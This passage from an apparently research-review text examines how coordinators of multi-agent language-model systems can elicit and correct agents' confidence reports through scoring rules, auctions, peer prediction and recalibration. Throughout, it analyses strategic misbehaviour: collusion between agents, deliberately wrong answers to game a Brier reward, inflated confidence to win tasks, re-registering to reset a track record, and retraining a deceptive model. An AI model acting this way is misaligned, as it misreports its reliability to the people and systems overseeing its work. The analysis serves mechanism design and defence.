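The displacement charge also makes collusion possible. Suppose one operator runs two agents with chances of 0.80 and 0.75, and an outsider's chance is 0.50. If all three report honestly, the first agent gets the task and pays a charge of 0.75. If the second agent reports 0.50 instead, the charge falls to 0.50. The second agent's expected Brier payment falls by only 0.0625, so the operator gains 0.1875. Compensated scoring prevents this because each agent's net payoff depends only on its own report and result. Zhou and colleagues list collusion among the problems they haven't solved.

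Both rules also assume that agents choose their answers before considering payment. Otherwise, an agent could deliberately answer wrong, report 0% confidence and earn the maximum of 1, as it could when trained on the Brier score alone. Under audited pivot scoring, an honest agent with a 0.80 chance of being correct, facing a rival at 0.75, expects only 0.89. The remedy is to pay the same extra point for every correct answer, whether or not the agent is selected.

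Finally, a payment works only if it changes how the agent reports its confidence. In these experiments, the payments were described in a prompt. Elsewhere, they would have to serve as a training reward or go to an operator who then adjusts the model. Neither approach has been tested with these rules.

### Auctions that pay for results

An auction can make agents pay for overconfidence without scoring their confidence separately. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which model providers bid for each query. Each bid states the provider's cost and the probability that the buyer will accept its answer. The buyer scores each bid by multiplying the probability by the value of a good answer and subtracting the cost, then picks the bid with the highest score. The winner receives the full value only if the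 buyer accepts its answer, but pays the runner-up's score either way.

Suppose a good answer is worth 10, and the winning provider receives the value of its answer minus the other provider's score. Provider A has a 0.9 chance of giving a good answer and a cost of 3, for a score of 6. Provider B has a 0.7 chance and a cost of 2, for a score of 5. A wins and expects a profit of 9 − 5 − 3 = 1. If B claims a chance of 0.9, its score rises to 7 and it wins, but it then expects 7 − 6 − 2 = −1. Winning is profitable only for the provider with the higher true score. When A's answer fails, it owes the buyer 5, so providers must keep money in reserve.

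The auction gives providers a reason to report the combined score honestly, but not the probability. Provider A could claim a chance of 1.0 and a cost of 4 without changing the outcome. A coordinator therefore can't use the stated probability to decide which doubtful answers to send to a person. The probability also measures how likely the buyer is to approve an answer, not how likely it is to be correct. If the buyer's evaluator overrates fluent answers, even honest bids will overstate the chance that those answers are correct.

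Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that seeing rivals' bids would not change a provider's estimate of the chance that the buyer will accept its answer. If seeing them would shift that estimate by up to 0.05, the provider in the example above could gain as much as 0.5 by misreporting, which is half of A's expected profit. The assumption is doubtful when all the bids respond to the same hard question.

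In tests with 11 older models on six benchmarks, the auction achieved a better trade-off between cost and quality than five other routing methods. However, small neural networks produced the bids, without any strategic misreporting, so only the proof supports the claim that the auction resists dishonest bids.

Two other routing auctions from 2026 do not give agents an incentive to report their confidence honestly. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives providers a reason to be honest about their costs, but assumes that everyone already knows which providers can do each task. *IEMAS*, by a different team also cited as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), promises truthful reporting of capabilities, but its payments are designed to influence the clients who request work. It assumes that agents are honest about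 costs, and a central program predicts each agent's quality from past results. Whether a "truthful" auction encourages honest confidence reports therefore depends on which information its payments cover.

### When nobody sees the outcome

All of these rules only work if someone eventually finds out whether an answer was right. For some work, such as judging a research proposal, that may never happen. Peer prediction uses other agents' answers in place of the missing outcome.

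*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one agent will give a particular answer, then estimates it again after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. An answer that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 scores 0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.25 to 0.125 scores −0.69. The rationale is that an agent that understands a question can help to predict even the mistakes of agents that don't.

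If all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. But there are worse equilibria, such as one where every agent answers at random. No answer then helps to predict another, so no agent can improve its score by becoming honest alone. Where starting beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal if the pool is large and varied enough. For a question with four options and moderate differences in belief, their formula requires about 720 agents and 720 experts to make the gain from lying less than 0.1 with 95% probability, though fewer may be enough in practice.

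The experiments used far smaller groups and still worked well. Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made deceptive, to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, a model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

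This method scores answers rather than probabilities. To score confidence reports, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) replaces the outcome with a noisy substitute, such as a reviewer's verdict, and corrects the score for the noise. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build the substitute from the other agents' predictions.

Payments based on a reviewer's verdict need to be corrected for the reviewer's errors. Suppose a reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. An agent whose answer has a 0.90 chance of being right will get a favourable verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the coordinator applied the Brier payment directly to the verdict, the agent would do best by reporting 0.74 instead of 0.90. To correct this, the coordinator can take 0.8 times the payment for the verdict it received, subtract 0.2 times the payment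 for the opposite verdict, and divide by 0.6. For a report of 0.90, this gives 1.257 after a favourable verdict and −0.077 after an unfavourable one. If the answer is right, those payments average 0.99, which is what the agent would have received if the coordinator had known the truth.

The coordinator has to know the error rate, and the reviewer's errors must not depend on the agent's. Copies of one model easily violate the second condition. If they share a misconception, they will confirm each other's wrong answers, and a confident report of a shared error will earn a high score. Reviewers built on different models should help, to the extent that their mistakes differ.

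Even a perfect substitute for the outcome only restores an ordinary proper score. If the report also wins the agent a task, the agent still receives the lump gain at the cutoff, and the coordinator has to deduct it as before.

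## Pipelines that combine agents' self-assessments

Many pipelines use agents' confidence reports unchanged, or correct them using each agent's past results, without rewarding honest reporting. Choosing between agents this way works only if the agent with the higher confidence, after any correction, is more often right about the same question. Recent tests showed clear gains in some settings and losses in others.

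### Votes and routing

Jiang and colleagues describe confidence-weighted voting as the core of ReConcile, a 2024 system in which language models hold a round-table discussion. They applied this rule to 9,653 decisions from their recorded discussions of olympiad mathematics, and it gave a correct answer 50.1% of the time. The figure was 49.6% for a plain majority vote, 49.7% for following the most confident agent, and 49.0% for choosing at random.

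The rule made so little difference because the agents were three copies of one model, and only about 11% of decisions offered both a right and a wrong answer. Even a perfect judge would have reached only 54.9%.

Jiang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a second model and with biology questions. The last two columns show how often each rule picked a correct answer.

| Model and subject | AUROC | Most confident agent | Random choice |
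|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In three of the four settings, the coordinator would have done better to ignore the reports and pick a usable answer at random, even though the agents gained nothing from being picked.

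The results in the second row are consistent because AUROC compares answers across all the questions, while a router has to compare answers to the same question. An AUROC of 0.64 means that right answers tended to have higher reports overall. But if every agent reports 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, the AUROC will be well above 0.5 and the reports will be useless for choosing between agents. A developer who wants to route by confidence therefore has to test how well the reports rank answers to the same question.

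Another weakness of routing in this design is that the agent that wins the private poll can change its answer when it writes its public message. In the gpt-oss mathematics discussions, the public answer differed from the polled one 20.4% of the time. In those cases, the winning confidence was for an answer that the other agents never saw. Switching lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in this setting and raised it in the other three.

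### Showing confidence during a debate

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 on four sets of questions. Each message included a confidence score, which the researchers had recalibrated using separate questions. With their main method of recalibrating stated confidence, accuracy was 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points higher than in the same debates without scores.

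Some of that gain may come from how the system chose its final answer. When the agents still disagreed at the end, the system with scores used the more confident agent's answer, while the system without them picked at random. But each agent's final accuracy also rose, so the scores seem to have helped agents decide when to change their answers too. Debate didn't always improve accuracy, though. On one set of arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone got 76.0% right, while its debate with GPT-4o-mini got 73.0%.

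The method did much worse when another team tested it. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tried it with pairs of smaller models on five tasks. On four of them, including hate speech detection and judging a writer's stance, it scored 3 to 7 points below the better model alone. On the fifth, academic questions, it gained 4 points. Ordinary debate without confidence scores produced nearly the same losses and gains, so showing the scores changed little.

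*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* offers a tally model to explain when confidence should help. If every answer counts equally, the expected probability of the right answer stays the same from round to round. Weighting answers by confidence makes that probability rise, but the proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right. Without that link, weighting can let a wrong answer beat a correct majority. For example, if three agents give the right answer at 0.6 confidence and two give a wrong one at 0.95, the wrong answer wins by 1.9 to 1.8.

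To strengthen the link, the researchers trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence. Five copies of a trained model then debated for five rounds. On graduate-level science questions that the training had not covered, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2% with debate, compared with 29.0% with a majority vote.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on confidence. A control version of Llama, trained only to pick the best answer with no reward for its confidence, reached 35.0% when its debates started from a more varied set of answers. With the same varied start, the confidence-trained version again reached 35.2%. Across both models and all the question sets, confidence training beat the control in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 5.2 points. Confidence reports seem to improve results, but usually only slightly, even after training that rewards accurate reports.

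### Recalibration step by step

To recalibrate an agent's confidence reports, the coordinator records each report and whether the answer was right, groups reports with similar confidence levels, and calculates the share of right answers in each group. When a new report arrives, the coordinator replaces the reported confidence with the share for the matching group.

Suppose an agent has 300 tasks. Its chance of success is 0.5 on 100 of them, 0.7 on another 100 and 0.9 on the rest. The coordinator gives a task to a person if the agent's chance appears to be below 0.6.

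| Agent's reports | Figures the coordinator uses | Tasks the agent keeps | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high, not recalibrated | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 300 | 90 |
| 0.1 too high, recalibrated | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.99 on every task, recalibrated | 0.7 for all | 300 | 90 |

A coordinator can use an agent's track record to fully correct a consistent shift in its confidence reports. But if every report is 0.99, the track record doesn't help the coordinator choose which hundred tasks the person should take.

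In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics data, a rule that accepted every answer reported with a confidence of 0.7 or more would have accepted 75% of answers, and only 59% of those were right. After recalibration, the same threshold accepted 14% of answers, and 91% of those were right. However, 86% of answers would then have to be escalated to a person, instead of 25%.

As in the earlier three-agent example, better routing requires correcting each agent's confidence reports separately. If agent A is right 60% of the time when it reports 0.9, and agent B is right 70% of the time when it reports 0.7, a router that picks the agent with the highest confidence will switch from A to B once the reports are corrected.

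*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) corrects each agent's reported confidence using its past accuracy. The coordinator divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each agent and band, it keeps one running average of how often the agent was right and another of the confidence it reported. Each new result moves both averages 4% of the way towards their new values. The coordinator then multiplies the agent's next report in that band by the first average divided by the second. An agent that reports 0.90 on average in the top band and is right 60% of the time there gets a factor of 0.67, which turns a new report of 0.90 into 0.60.

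A factor based on only a few results would be unreliable, so the method blends it with the agent's factor for all bands combined. Suppose the agent above has 50 results in the top band and 50 in the middle one, where it reports 0.50 and is right half the time. Its combined factor is (30 + 25)/(45 + 25), or 0.79. With 50 results, the top band's own factor gets a weight of 50/(50 + 100), or one third. The blended factor is 0.75, so a report of 0.90 becomes 0.67. As results accumulate, the corrected report moves towards 0.60.

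### What recalibration gained

Armstrong tested the method on 18 models that wrote programs, and used automatic tests to check which programs worked. On the hardest set, BigCodeBench, models that reported more confidence tended to perform worse (correlation of −0.69). When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time.

| Programming problems | Correct program chosen, raw confidence | Correct program chosen, recalibrated | More confident of two models is right, raw | Recalibrated |
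|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.5% | 95.3% | 47% | 82% |
| MBPP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 50% | 81% |
| BigCodeBench | 13.9% | 27.9% | 42% | 63% |

The gain on HumanEval in the first pair of columns is too small to distinguish from chance. The raw figures also depend on how the coordinator breaks ties, which were very common because many models reported the same round numbers. With random tie-breaking, recalibration gained 9 to 13 points on all three sets.

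*Agora*, the auction paper described at the start, reports the same reversal when bids use recalibrated confidence. It specifies no payments to or from the winner, so the auction itself does not reward honesty.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
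| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the auction with raw confidence did worse than the best single model. Recalibration helped most on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant passage and the other at reasoning about it. On SciCode, the recalibrated auction barely beat the best single model, perhaps because the correction came from competitive programming problems instead of scientific ones.

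Some of these figures overstate the auction's benefit. AIME has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the system updated its corrections with the true answers during the test, and without them it scored 70.7%. Splitting each question into steps without an auction already scored 70.0%.

All these gains come from benchmarks, and the models had no stake in being chosen. None of the studies covers a deployed system or a marketplace where operators earn money when a coordinator picks their agent.

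### When the track record is out of date

Armstrong proves that if a coordinator moves its estimate by the same proportion after a success as after a failure, the estimate is right on average. Counting failures double to punish overconfidence would make the estimate too low. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, it would settle at 0.6/(0.6 + 2 × 0.4), or 43%. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent and that the agent's success rate in the band never changes, so it doesn't cover agents that adapt to the correction. The models in the experiments couldn't adapt, because they kept no memory between tasks and weren't shown how the coordinator was adjusting their reports.

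If an agent does adapt, the coordinator overestimates it for a while. Suppose an agent's reports of 0.9 have been right 80% of the time. Its developer then retrains it to win more work, and it starts reporting 0.9 on harder tasks, where it succeeds 60% of the time. With a 4% update and no blending, the coordinator's estimate falls below 0.70 only after about 17 more results. If the developer then retrains the agent again, the estimate will lag again.

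Returning under a new name works even better. The method starts with a factor of 1, so it takes a newcomer's 0.9 at face value. An agent that the coordinator had corrected down to 0.60 can open a new account and count as 0.90 again. If the coordinator requires 0.70, the agent will keep getting work for about 26 results. The coordinator could instead set each newcomer's starting factor by how often earlier newcomers' reports came true, but this would also mark down honest newcomers because others had inflated their reports.

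The record also becomes less accurate if the coordinator sees results only for the agent it picks. Armstrong let the method learn on easier programming problems with full feedback, then moved it to BigCodeBench. When full feedback continued, the calibration error was about 12 or 13 points. When only the agent with the highest corrected confidence received an update, the error rose by 30 to 34 points. Agents that the coordinator rarely picks keep their old corrections, even when those no longer fit, because the coordinator doesn't see the results that would reveal the problem.

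### Choosing which answers to check

A person who can check only some of the answers might start with the ones reported with the lowest confidence. This is sensible if agents report honestly, but it can be worse than checking at random if they inflate their confidence.

Suppose there are 100 answers and the person can check 20. Half come from strong agents, which report 0.9 and are right 90% of the time. The other half come from weak agents, which are right 50% of the time and should report 0.5. That makes 30 wrong answers, so checking 20 at random finds 6 on average. Now suppose the weak agents report 0.95 for some of their answers instead.

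| Weak agents' answers reported at 0.95 | Errors found in the 20 lowest reports | Errors found at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |

Inflation does no harm up to 60%, because the honest low reports are enough to fill the person's time. Past 80%, the person spends most of the time checking strong agents and does worse than checking at random. The tipping point depends on the numbers chosen, but checking low reports is worse than checking at random whenever the answers with low reports contain fewer errors than average. This can also happen without inflation, as it did with Gemma's mathematics answers, which had an AUROC of 0.44 without any competition.

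A coordinator that checks only low reports can't tell that it has passed this point, so some of the checks have to be random. In the example, random checks would soon show that answers reported at 0.95 are right half the time, and the person could then start checking those.

Checking some of an agent's answers can also help estimate its overall accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests this with GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The method groups answers by reported confidence, checks some from each group, and weights each group's results by its size. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more checks, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number.

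A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sorting answers by confidence and checking each group in proportion to its size therefore helps as much as roughly 60 extra random checks. Giving every group the same number of checks is much worse than ignoring confidence, because most answers fall into a few high-confidence groups, which then get too few checks. False reports would make the sorting less useful, but they wouldn't bias the estimate, because the method counts the errors found in each group and doesn't rely on the reported numbers.

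### Calibrated reports that combine badly

Suppose two calibrated agents each report 0.8 for the same answer to a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. If they relied on separate evidence, the chance that the answer is right is (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.94, and a coordinator that averages the reports is too cautious. If they read the same document and drew the same conclusion from it, the chance is still 0.8, and a coordinator that uses this formula is overconfident. The coordinator can't tell from the reports alone which case applies.

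Elahi and colleagues measured where debating models fall between these extremes. They combined two agents' confidence with the formula above and multiplied the resulting log-odds by a factor fitted to past results. A factor of 1 would mean that the agents' evidence was independent, and for two equally confident agents, 0.5 would mean that the second added nothing. The fitted factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median was 0.65, which turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.86, so the second agent's agreement added some evidence but much less than independent confirmation would have. With stated confidence, this adjustment cut the calibration error from 11 points to 6.

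Wang (2026) argues in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* that calibrated models with correlated beliefs will produce a combined forecast that is too low for uncommon events. Wang describes this as an unintended result of each model giving the report with the best expected Brier score. In the main simulation, five agents forecast an event that happens 30% of the time, and the coordinator acts if their average forecast is above 0.3. Wang reports that the share of missed events rises from 2.8% to 20.3%.

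The argument fails because its assumptions conflict. It assumes that each agent's belief is calibrated and that the true chance equals the average of all the agents' beliefs. Suppose there are two agents. When the first believes 0.7, calibration means that the event happens 70% of the time, so the second agent's belief must also average 0.7 in those cases. The same must hold with the agents reversed, and both conditions can hold only if the two beliefs are always identical. In that case, neither agent has any reason to report anything other than its belief.

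Dropping the calibration requirement removes the conflict, but agents would still misreport their beliefs. With two agents and a correlation of 0.5, an agent with a belief of 0.7 would typically expect the other's to be 0.5 and would report the average, 0.6. An agent with a belief of 0.1 would expect the other's to be 0.2 and report 0.15. Agents report high beliefs as lower and low beliefs as higher, and the changes average zero. If expectations follow this linear pattern, the average report is above 0.3 exactly when the average belief is, so the coordinator misses no additional events.

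Wang's constant downward shift comes from an algebra mistake. The proof depends on the average of b(1 − y) − (1 − b)y, where b is the belief and y is the outcome. This simplifies to b − y, which averages to zero, but the proof replaces it with b − 2by. The simulation's reported average bias of −0.375 also can't be right if it covers all cases, because forecasts of an event with a 30% base rate can't be more than 0.30 too low on average.

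The experiments on real data don't show the effect. Wang trained five models on each of three datasets of network attacks and card fraud, and their forecasts correlated at 0.96 or more. The Brier-based rule missed 1.0%, 4.3% and 16.1% of events. Wang's preferred rule, which gives more weight to agents that improve the joint decision, missed 0.9%, 4.1% and 16.2%. Calibrated agents can produce a miscalibrated combined forecast because of the way the coordinator handles shared evidence.

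### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own statement

A coordinator can also look for signs of confidence that the agent doesn't write itself, such as the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer (token probability). In ordinary conditions, this isn't a better signal than stated confidence. Lin and Hooi got similar results with both. In Elahi and colleagues' tests of single models, stated confidence had a slightly better Brier score on all five tasks after rescaling.

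Any advantage of token probabilities over written confidence scores would have to appear under competition, because a model can't raise a token probability by writing a higher number. But training can raise it, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they compared models before and after post-training. And if the agent belongs to someone else, its operator supplies the probabilities and could alter them.

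*Proxy Confidence* (2026) avoids relying on the operator by using a second model's token probabilities to judge the agent's actions. The researchers inserted one error into each run of an agent's calls to outside tools and allowed one check per run. Checking the call with the lowest proxy confidence repaired the error in 92% of runs on one benchmark and 65% on another, while checking a random call repaired about 40% on both. On a third benchmark, AppWorld, the signal identified errors no better than chance, and random numbers helped the agent as much as the signal did. The planted errors in the first two tests may also be easier to spot than the agent's own.

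Another option is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly, and least well for the most consistent frontier model. On 77% of a set of hard science questions, at least 80% of that model's answers agreed, and the shared answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Different companies' models also made the same confident errors more often than chance. Agreement is hard for an agent to fake if the coordinator does the sampling, but an operator who does it can send the same answer several times.

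Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Lin and colleagues list internal states among the signals available with full access to the model. A firm that runs its own agents may have that access, but a coordinator dealing with another company's agent usually won't.

The choice of signal matters more in long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested how well four models' stated confidence predicted their reliability during tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict reliability better than the step number alone. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

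The most direct alternative is to check the work itself. The other signals also depend on such checks, because recalibration, probes and the discount for shared evidence are all learned from verified answers. Armstrong's automatic tests, for example, supplied a result for every model on every problem. When a coordinator has several finished answers, a reliable check can replace the confidence reports entirely. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics test with Gemma, the most confident agent was correct 36.2% of the time, while a coordinator able to recognise a correct answer would have found one 56.6% of the time.
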